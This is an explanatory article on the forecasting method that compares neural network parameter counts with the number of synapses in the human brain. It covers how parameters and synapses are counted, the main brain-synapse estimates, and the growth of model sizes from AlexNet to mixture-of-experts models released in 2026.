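# Extrapolating Neural Network Parameter Counts to the Number of Synapses in the Human Brain

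## What is a parameter, and why is it compared with a synapse?

Extrapolating neural network parameter counts to the number of synapses in the human brain is a method of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A parameter is a number inside a neural network that training adjusts, most often the weight of one connection. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. Forecasters who use the method extend the growth trend in the largest networks' parameter counts to estimate the year when they will match the number of synapses in a human brain. Some use that year only to predict when a network will reach that size, while others use it to predict when AI will have human-level ability.

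AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had about 60 million parameters. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the Kimi (2026) launch announcement. Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain usually range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), and a network with that many parameters is "brain-scale". Kimi K3 would need about 36 times as many parameters to reach the bottom of the range and about 360 times as many to reach the top.

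### Artificial neurons and their parameters

An artificial neuron takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Quanta Magazine (2021) calls this weight "synaptic" and describes it as a number for the importance of that input. Most networks also add a bias, an adjustable number that raises or lowers the sum regardless of the inputs. A fixed rule then turns the sum into the neuron's output. One common rule keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. The rule has to be non-linear, because otherwise many layers of neurons could compute only what a single layer can.

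Suppose a neuron has three inputs with the values 1, 2 and 3. Its weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and its bias is 0.3. The sum is

(0.5 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) + 0.3 = 0.3,

which is positive, so the output is 0.3. This neuron has four parameters, three weights and a bias, and Google's *Neural networks*, a page from an online course, gives the same count for a model with three inputs and one output. The inputs themselves are not parameters, since they change with every example.

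Training sets the values of the parameters. If the correct output in the example were 0.6, the neuron's output would be too low by 0.3. Raising the third weight by 0.1 would add the missing 0.3, because that weight multiplies an input of 3, while raising the first weight by the same amount would add only 0.1. A training algorithm calculates these effects for every parameter at once, adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over a very large number of examples.

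A network consists of neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are "hidden". Consider a network with 3 inputs, 4 hidden neurons and 2 output neurons, in which every neuron receives a connection from everything in the layer before it:

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inputs to 4 hidden neurons | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 | 16 |
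| 4 hidden neurons to 2 outputs | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Whole network | 20 | 6 | 26 |

In lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, the same network has six neurons and 20 weights. The three inputs are not counted as neurons because they do no calculation. The six biases bring the total to 26 parameters. A network with 100 trillion parameters would have as many parameters as about 3.8 trillion copies of this one.

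A layer with *m* inputs and *n* neurons has *m* × *n* weights and *n* biases, so the number of weights grows much faster than the number of neurons. Doubling every layer of the small network, to 6 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, doubles the neurons to 12 but quadruples the weights to 80. Biases soon become negligible in number. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights and only 1,000 biases. For this reason, people often use "parameters" and "weights" as synonyms for large models, and sometimes "connections" as well. "Connections" is less precise because some networks use one weight for many connections. An image-recognition network, for example, may apply the same few weights at every position in a picture.

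### Synapses and the origin of the comparison

A biological neuron signals by firing, which means producing a brief electrical pulse called an action potential. The pulse travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses at its end. The synapses then release chemicals called transmitters, which raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell, according to *Synaptic plasticity*, a University of Pittsburgh course page. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving cell fires too. According to *Basic Biology of a Neuron as Detector*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, about 85% of a neuron's inputs make it more likely to fire (excitatory) and the other 15% make it less likely (inhibitory).

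Synapses also differ in strength, and their strength can change. In a 2023 video for the neuroscience education site BrainFacts, Chauhan and Agarwal describe synaptic plasticity as the brain's ability to change the strength of the signals that pass through each synapse. Neuroscientists regard plasticity as a main mechanism of learning and memory.

Weights are compared with synapses because a weight with a large magnitude gives one artificial neuron a large influence on another, as a strong synapse does between biological neurons. A positive weight corresponds to an excitatory synapse and a negative weight to an inhibitory one. Training changes weights much as experience changes synapses. The bias is similar to a biological neuron's firing threshold, since it determines how much input the artificial neuron needs before its output rises above zero.

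Parameters resemble synapses because the people who devised artificial neural networks took the brain as their model. In 1943 the neuroscientists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a neuron could be thought of as a logic device that is either on or off, and that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations with true and false statements. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who regards their work as a description of the first artificial neural network. A few years later, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of nodes with adjustable connection strengths that can recover a stored pattern from a noisy or incomplete version. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial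 neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* traces modern deep learning back through Hopfield's network to Hebb's account of learning.

When Hopfield and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton won that prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained their field in the same terms in its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*. Nodes stand for the brain's neurons, and they influence one another through connections that "can be likened to synapses" and that training strengthens or weakens. The Academy's poster, *Nobelposter 2024 physics* (2025), adds that there are "significant differences" between artificial and biological networks. The notes for CS231n, a Stanford University course on image recognition, likewise say that the field was first inspired by biology but has since become a matter of engineering.

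Comparisons between artificial neural networks and the brain count connections rather than neurons because learning takes place in the connections. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes it as a basic tenet of neuroscience, shared by many approaches in AI, that information is stored in the weights of connections between neurons. On that view, the number of connections, rather than the number of neurons, indicates how much a network can learn and retain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and even the low estimate of 100 trillion synapses means more than 1,000 synapses for each neuron.

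### Terms for describing large models

Most of the largest networks are language models, which process text in units called tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, averaging about three quarters of an English word.

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. The 26-parameter network above is dense, since it uses every weight in every calculation. A mixture of experts has many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small component called a router that selects a few of them to process each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. Sparsity is the number of total parameters divided by the number of active parameters.

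The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a dense model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and a mixture of experts with 36 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active, so its sparsity is 9. The largest models are sparser still. The Kimi K3 model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, a sparsity of about 27. The choice of count greatly affects any comparison with the brain, because 100 trillion synapses is about 36 times Kimi K3's total parameters but about 960 times its active parameters. Extrapolations normally use the total.

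Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also counts a multiply-and-add as two FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

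Kimi K3's predecessor has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, and the main phase of its training used 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). The formula therefore gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total instead of active parameters would make the estimate 31 times too high. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate for any model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 300 times as much. Training compute and parameter count are thus separate measures of a model's scale, and a model can be large by one measure without being equally large by the other.

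### The extrapolation argument

People have also compared parameters with synapses for purposes other than forecasting. *gpt 175bee*, a self-described "whimsical" post on the web forum LessWrong, proposed the "beepower" as a unit of model size. One beepower is a billion parameters, because a bee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 beepower, and a network on the scale of the human brain would have at least 100,000.

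The forecasting argument goes further. Its proponents seldom write it out in full, but it needs four premises:

- The growth premise: the parameter counts of the largest networks grow exponentially, and will continue to do so until they reach the brain's number.
- The synapse premise: the human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- The equivalence premise: one parameter does roughly the work of one synapse.
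- The ability premise: a network equal in size to the brain would have ability comparable to a human's.

The growth premise implies a doubling time, the time in which the parameter count becomes twice as large. If *N* is the size of the largest network now, *B* is the number of synapses in the brain and *D* is the doubling time, the date follows from

years to brain scale = *D* × log₂(*B* / *N*).

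The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Starting from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, it takes about 5.2 doublings to reach 100 trillion and about 8.5 to reach 1,000 trillion. If parameter counts doubled every year, reaching 100 trillion would take about 5 years and reaching 1,000 trillion about 8.5 years. If they doubled every two years, it would take twice as long.

*B* is the number of synapses in the human brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) estimates it at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, while Chauhan and Agarwal give around 10¹⁵. Because parameter counts grow exponentially, a tenfold uncertainty in *B* shifts the projected date by only about 3.3 doubling times.

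Forecasters can adjust the equivalence premise. A forecaster who thinks that a synapse does more than a parameter can assume how many parameters it takes to match one synapse, and multiply *B* by that number. Ten parameters per synapse would add another 3.3 doublings, and 1,000 would add ten. The ability premise then applies to a network whose size matches the brain's after this conversion.

Together, the growth and synapse premises give the year in which some network will have as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Anyone who knows the sizes of the largest models can check this forecast. Adding the equivalence premise gives a date for a network whose parameters could do about as much work as the brain's synapses. A date for human-level AI requires all four premises.

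Published versions of the argument often contain only some of its premises. In a 2023 profile of Hinton, TIME wrote that at the current rate of growth it could take less than five years for AI systems to have 100 trillion connections, roughly as many as the human brain. That sentence relies on the premises about growth and synapses but makes no claim about ability, although a reader may easily infer one. The podcaster Lex Fridman came closer to the whole argument in the 2020 video *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*. He treated synapses and parameters as the same kind of thing and asked how well a model would perform with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. He said that 100 trillion might be enough for "some magical performance", but that approximating the brain might also take a much larger network.

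Hinton told CBS News, in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than a person does. He inferred that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Someone who reasons this way accepts the comparison of counts but does not expect AI to need 100 trillion parameters to rival people.

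## How many synapses does a human brain have?

No one has counted every synapse in a human brain. Researchers arrive at estimates such as 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ by counting the synapses in small pieces of tissue and scaling up by volume, or by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. Most of the human data come from the neocortex, the folded sheet that makes up most of the brain's outer surface.

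### Counting neurons

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a technique called the isotropic fractionator. As *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* explains, researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent and collect the cell nuclei. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a small sample represents the whole. They count the nuclei in the sample under a microscope, then find what fraction contain NeuN, a protein that marks most types of neuron.

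In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group applied this technique to the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the four individual results, which ranged from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considered sex, age and brain weight as explanations for the gap and found none convincing.

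According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the cerebral cortex, which consists mainly of neocortex, has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%. Most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. AI Impacts notes that a granule cell has a handful of synapses, whereas a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000. The total number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the total number of synapses.

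### Counting synapses in the neocortex

The main count of human synapses comes from the University of Aarhus in Denmark. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (Tang, Nyengaard et al., 2001) estimated an average of 164 trillion in the brains of five young men. *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* (2003), which describes the method more fully, gives an average of 165 trillion.

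The researchers first measured the volume of the neocortex. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slices, laid a grid of points over the slices and counted the points that fell on neocortex. They then took two small blocks of tissue at random from each of four regions, stained the synapses and cut the blocks into sections less than 100 nanometres thick for an electron microscope.

The researchers compared two neighbouring sections and counted a synapse only if it appeared in one and not in the other, which gave large and small synapses the same chance of being counted. Counting every synapse visible in a section would have given too high a total, because large synapses extend through more sections and are more likely to appear in any given one. The researchers also corrected for the tissue's shrinkage during preparation, which averaged 22% by volume.

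The average density was 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre, or 280 million per cubic millimetre, and the average volume of the neocortex was 590 cubic centimetres:

280 million per mm³ × 590,000 mm³ ≈ 165 trillion synapses.

The five totals ranged from 130 to 193 trillion. The researchers counted an average of only 288 synapses per hemisphere, so each counted synapse represented more than 500 billion in the whole neocortex. They estimated the error for a single brain at about 14%, and attributed about two thirds of the variance between brains to imprecise measurement. Individual regions varied much more than the totals. In the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, the density was 0.16 per cubic micrometre in one man and 0.61 in another.

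Applying Goriely's calculation for neurons to these five totals gives a 95% confidence interval of about 130 to 200 trillion for the average number of synapses. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for any bias in the method, and it applies only to young men. Evidence on women is contradictory. *The Sexual Dimorphic Synapse* cites one study that found more synapses per unit volume in men's temporal cortex than in women's, and another that found two to three times as many in one layer of women's temporal cortex as in men's. In the second study, individuals differed by a factor of 1.5 to 4.

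Many writers cite *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) for a figure of about 150 trillion synapses. This is probably not an independent confirmation, because the article summarises earlier sampling studies and Bente Pakkenberg was also an author of the 2003 account from Aarhus.

### A calculation from one cubic millimetre

A much more detailed reconstruction gives a lower number. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1.05-cubic-millimetre piece of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The researchers cut it into 5,019 sections, photographed each with an electron microscope and used software to trace the cells and find the synapses. The software detected 149.9 million synapses, and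 after checking a selection by hand, the researchers estimated the true number at about 153 million.

Scaling the detected synapses up to the volume of neocortex in the Aarhus study gives

149.9 million ÷ 1.05 mm³ ≈ 143 million per mm³

143 million per mm³ × 590,000 mm³ ≈ 84 trillion synapses,

which is about half the Aarhus total. Part of the difference may lie in the tissue. The piece included some white matter, which consists mostly of axons and has few synapses. It also had about a third fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than earlier microscope studies had found in human temporal cortex.

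Scaling by neurons instead of volume removes most of the discrepancy. The piece contained 16,087 neurons, which works out to about 9,300 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex gives about 150 trillion synapses.

The number of synapses per neuron is the piece's 150 million synapses divided by its number of neurons, not its total number of cells. The piece contained about 57,000 cells, but more than 32,000 were glia, which support and insulate neurons, and about 8,000 belonged to blood vessels. Dividing by all the cells gives only 2,600 synapses per cell. Multiplying that figure by 16 billion neurons would give 42 trillion synapses, less than a third of the correct product.

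Neither study settles how many synapses a human brain has. The Aarhus group chose synapses at random from the whole neocortex but counted very few. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found half a million times as many as the Aarhus group counted per hemisphere, but all of them came from one spot in one patient's brain.

### Why other estimates are higher

Some of the highest figures come from wrongly applying the neocortex's average number of synapses per neuron to the whole brain. The Aarhus group divided its synapse total by an earlier count of neocortical neurons and got 6,940 synapses per neuron. A 2005 article in the journal Neurology, quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, rounded this to 7,000 and multiplied it by 20 billion neocortical neurons to get 140 trillion synapses. Wikipedia once gave 7,000 as the average for all the brain's neurons, then thought to number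 100 billion, which implies 700 trillion synapses. AI Impacts traced the apparent mistake to the Neurology article's figure for the neocortex. Most neurons outside the neocortex are granule cells, which have very few synapses.

The ratio of synapses to neurons also depends on the neuron count used. If the neocortex has 16 billion neurons, 165 trillion synapses is about 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying that ratio by 100 billion neurons gives 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the usual range, but this applies a ratio for the neocortex to a neuron count for the whole brain.

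Some writers instead reduce the product. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves it, because each synapse joins two neurons and might otherwise be counted twice. Halving makes sense if the ratio counts both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and those where it sends them. It would be a mistake with the Aarhus ratio, which is all synapses divided by all neurons.

Other high figures describe children. The Wikipedia passage that AI Impacts examined gave about 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) synapses for a three-year-old and 100 to 500 trillion for an adult. Peter Huttenlocher's *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) measured one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 brains, from newborns to 90-year-olds. Density peaked at age one to two, about 50% above the adult average, and fell between the ages of 2 and 16. Adding 50% to the Aarhus total gives only about 250 trillion.

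Huttenlocher's adult density, however, was 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre, about four times the Aarhus average. Multiplying it by 590 cubic centimetres of neocortex gives 650 trillion synapses for an adult, and nearly 1,000 trillion with the 50% increase. The figure for three-year-olds may have come from this calculation, although a small child's cortex is smaller than an adult's. The density is doubtful as an average for the neocortex because it comes from a single layer. Huttenlocher also counted the outlines of synapses in sections, and Tang and colleagues argue that such counts do not give a reliable number per unit volume.

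Newer measurements also point to more synapses than the Aarhus study found. In one form of volume electron microscopy, a beam removes thin layers from a block of tissue while a microscope photographs each new surface, letting researchers reconstruct and count every synapse in three dimensions. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in part of the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and lists 0.44 to 0.76 for several other areas of human cortex.

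These densities apply to neuropil, the mesh of fine fibres between cell bodies, which fills roughly 90% of the cortex. With that correction, 0.44 to 0.76 synapses per cubic micrometre corresponds to about 230 to 400 trillion in the neocortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes a similar density in its computer model, 0.66 per cubic micrometre, which would mean 390 trillion.

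The samples behind the higher densities came mostly from one of the cortex's six layers, so they may not represent its full depth. Even so, the disagreement is large. One of the listed areas, in the middle temporal gyrus, has 0.49 synapses per cubic micrometre of neuropil, while Shapson-Coe and colleagues' tissue from the same gyrus had 0.14 per cubic micrometre overall. The second figure includes the volume of cell bodies, blood vessels and a little white matter, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

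### From the neocortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts used volume and energy use as rough guides to extend the neocortical count to the whole brain. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses were equally dense everywhere, the whole brain would have about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if the number of synapses were proportional to energy use, the whole brain would have about 2.3 times as many. Multiplying the neocortical count of 140 trillion by these factors gives AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

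Research on mice supports the assumption that synapses are densest in and around the cortex. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, used mice with fluorescent versions of two proteins that occur at excitatory synapses. They compared the number of glowing spots with electron microscope counts in the hippocampus, and used the result to estimate minimum densities in more than a hundred regions. The minimum was 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per cubic micrometre in the part of the cortex that processes touch, 0.5 to 0.6 in the cerebellar cortex, and lower still in the brainstem.

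### Mice and honeybees

Networks that are far from human scale can be compared with smaller brains. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 1 billion synapses, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, nearly seven times as many as the human piece. A whole mouse brain has a volume of a little under half a cubic centimetre, so at densities of 0.5 to 2 synapses per cubic micrometre it would have very roughly 200 billion to 1 trillion synapses. Kimi K3 has more parameters than that, with 2.8 trillion.

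The honeybee figure of about 1 billion synapses, the basis of the "beepower" unit, is less secure because it does not come from a count of bee synapses. It refers to the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the bee's brain that play a role in learning and memory. Its proposers assumed that each of about 140,000 neurons had 7,000 synapses, the number per neuron that the Aarhus group had found in the human neocortex.

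### The range for the human brain

The following estimates use 590 cubic centimetres of neocortex and AI Impacts' multipliers of 1.3 and 2.3:

| Basis of the estimate | Synapses per mm³ of neocortex | Neocortex | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues, one piece of tissue | 143 million | 84 trillion | 110 to 190 trillion |
| Tang and colleagues, five brains | 280 million | 165 trillion | 215 to 380 trillion |
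| Volume electron microscopy, several areas | 400 to 680 million | 230 to 400 trillion | 300 to 920 trillion |

The lowest and highest whole-brain figures, 110 and 920 trillion, are close to 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The usual range is therefore a fair summary of the evidence, even though some of the calculations that made 10¹⁵ familiar were wrong. Reviews still quote it, including *Bioinspired organic materials for seamless neurohybrid interfaces* (2026). The Aarhus study is the only one of the three that sampled the whole neocortex, and its results suggest a number in the lower part of the range, around 200 to 400 trillion. Newer methods give higher densities, which justify keeping 10¹⁵ as the upper limit of "brain-scale".

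## How did parameter counts grow from AlexNet to Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 has about 47,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet, but the growth between 2012 and 2026 was uneven. Image-recognition networks became much more accurate between 2012 and 2015 without becoming steadily larger. Language models then grew more than a thousandfold in two years. The largest models of known size stopped growing after 2022, and since late 2024 the size records have come from mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, traces the longer history back to early networks with dozens of parameters.

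Each model below was among the largest of its time or changed how developers build large networks. "Weights" means the developer published the parameters, so anyone can count them.

| Model and maker | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Did the maker disclose the size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (AT&T) | 1998 | 60,000 | same | Yes, paper |
| AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 2012 | 60 million | same | Yes, paper |
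| VGG-19 (University of Oxford) | Sept 2014 | 144 million | same | Yes, weights |
| ResNet-152 (Microsoft) | Dec 2015 | 60 million | same | Yes, weights |
| Shazeer and colleagues' largest model (Google) | Jan 2017 | 137 billion | not given | Yes, paper |
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | same | Yes, weights |
| BERT-Large (Google) | Oct 2018 | 340 million | same | Yes, weights |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | same | Yes, weights |
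| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | same | Yes, paper |
| GShard (Google) | June 2020 | 600 billion | not given | Yes, paper |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | Jan 2021 | 1.6 trillion | not given | Yes, weights |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | same | Yes, paper |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | unknown | unknown | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | same | Yes, weights |
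| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Yes, weights |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Yes, weights |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Yes, weights |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Yes, weights |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Aug 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Yes, weights |
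| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Oct 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Yes, announcement |
| MiniMax M4 (MiniMax) | Dec 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Yes, announcement |

Disclosure matters because outside estimates can be very imprecise. In the Epoch AI data that Our World in Data republishes, the label "speculative" means that the 90% confidence interval for an entry's least certain figure extends up to a factor of 31 in either direction. That figure may be the model's training compute rather than its parameter count.

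### Image recognition

In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a convolutional network that read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks reuse small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image, so LeNet-5 needed only 60,000 parameters for about 340,000 connections.

AlexNet was also convolutional but had a thousand times as many parameters. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. Their entry got all five guesses wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

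Graphics processing units (GPUs) made a network of this size practical. These chips, originally designed for video games, perform many multiplications at once. AlexNet trained on two of them for five to six days. Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split the network between the two.

Nearly all of AlexNet's parameters were in its last three layers, where every neuron connected to everything in the previous layer. One of these layers had 9,216 inputs and 4,096 neurons, so it had 37.7 million weights. VGG-19, a deeper network from 2014, had 103 million of its 144 million parameters in a single layer of this type.

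Other designers then found ways to improve accuracy without these large layers. GoogLeNet, which narrowly beat the VGG entry in the 2014 contest, had about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57%. Its largest version had about as many parameters as AlexNet, though it had 152 layers and AlexNet had eight.

Very deep networks were hard to train before ResNet, which added shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to the group's output, so the layers have to learn only a correction to the input. ResNet also averages each filter's results over the whole image before the last layer, which therefore has only about 2 million weights.

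Parameter counts did not grow between AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and ResNet-152, which won in 2015, although ResNet-152 does roughly 16 times as many operations per image. Extra depth in a convolutional network adds more computation than parameters because each filter repeats its calculation at every position. More parameters would also have brought a risk of overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. The contest supplied only 1.2 million labelled photographs, and AlexNet had already needed measures against overfitting.

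### Language models and the transformer

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, or one that the developers have hidden, so they can train on almost any text without people labeling it. The need for labeled examples had been one of the main limits on the size of image-recognition networks.

The other change was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time because each step depends on the previous one. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once, which uses GPUs much more efficiently. An operation called attention determines how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens.

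OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, fewer than VGG-19. BERT-Large had 340 million that October and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion the following February. GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1.

OpenAI kept the same basic design throughout and made it deeper and wider. The width *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. Each layer has about 4*d*² weights for attention and 8*d*² for ordinary artificial neurons, so a model with *L* layers has

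parameters ≈ 12 × *L* × *d*².

GPT-1 had 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives 85 million. The parameters that represent its vocabulary make up most of the rest. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion.

It therefore had 8 times as many layers, each 16 times as wide, so those layers had 8 × 16² = 2,048 times as many weights in total.

A model as large as GPT-3 does not fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight and the quantities that the training algorithm uses to adjust it. At that rate, GPT-2 needed about 24 gigabytes, and a single Nvidia V100 GPU had up to 32 gigabytes. GPT-3 needed about 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of at least 88 such GPUs.

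Developers therefore had to split models across many chips, as AlexNet's designers had split theirs across two. In 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM project divided the calculations within each layer among eight GPUs and trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI also divided the calculations within GPT-3's layers, and it put different layers on different GPUs. By 2022 Google had trained PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 of its own AI chips.

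### Early mixtures of experts

Making a dense model such as GPT-3 or PaLM larger increases the computation needed for each token. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had already shown how to add parameters without a proportional increase in computation in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by inserting a mixture-of-experts layer into a recurrent network. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as GPT-2 had two years later.

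The extra parameters did not always help. Shazeer and colleagues compared models that had different numbers of experts but used about the same amount of computation per word. Predictions improved up to 65,536 experts, at 68 billion parameters, but got worse when they doubled the number of experts. They suggested that the largest model might be too sparse.

GShard brought mixtures of experts to the transformer in 2020. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it has more than 600 billion parameters and routes each token to two experts. Google trained it to translate 100 languages into English.

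In January 2021, William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer described the Switch Transformer, which simplified the design by sending each token to only one expert per layer. The largest version had 2,048 experts and 1.6 trillion parameters, but it did about a seventh as much computation per passage as T5, an earlier dense model from Google with 11 billion parameters.

The size of Fedus and colleagues' 1.6-trillion-parameter model was a poor guide to its ability. They also built a version with 395 billion parameters that did about seven times as much computation per passage. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text, the smaller version answered 89.6% of questions exactly right and the larger one 87.7%. The Chinese projects M6-10T and BaGuaLu soon went well beyond 1.6 trillion parameters, but they were meant to demonstrate training methods rather than to produce useful models.

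### From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3

After PaLM, the largest models of known size were smaller, as developers used more of their compute to train on more data. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM. Meta chose a dense design because it considered this more stable to train. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Google had used for PaLM.

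Growth resumed with mixtures of experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, was a small example. Its name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion parameters, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 47 billion in total and 13 billion active. The difference arises because the experts replace only part of each layer, and every token uses the rest, including the attention weights. If *s* is the number of shared parameters in billions, *e* is the number in one expert across all layers, and each token uses two of the eight experts, then

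*s* + 8*e* = 47
*s* + 2*e* = 13,

so *e* is about 5.7 and *s* about 1.7. With 64 experts of the same size instead of eight, the model would have about 364 billion parameters, and still only 13 billion would be active. Developers can therefore raise the total at little cost in computation, although they still need the memory to store it.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much computation a model can save by using only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active. Its training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Meta reported about 31 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer total parameters but 11 times as many active ones.

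Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 reached 1 trillion parameters in July 2025. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 384 experts and selects eight for each token. DeepSeek V4-Pro reached 1.6 trillion parameters in April 2026, the same total as the Switch Transformer five years earlier. But it uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so it does roughly 30 times as much computation per token as the Switch Transformer.

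Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi increased the number of experts to 896 and the number chosen to 16, and says the new design and training methods make K3 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布* (崔, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, quotes a company representative who likened parameters to the brain's neural connections and said that more parameters raise the limit of a model's ability.

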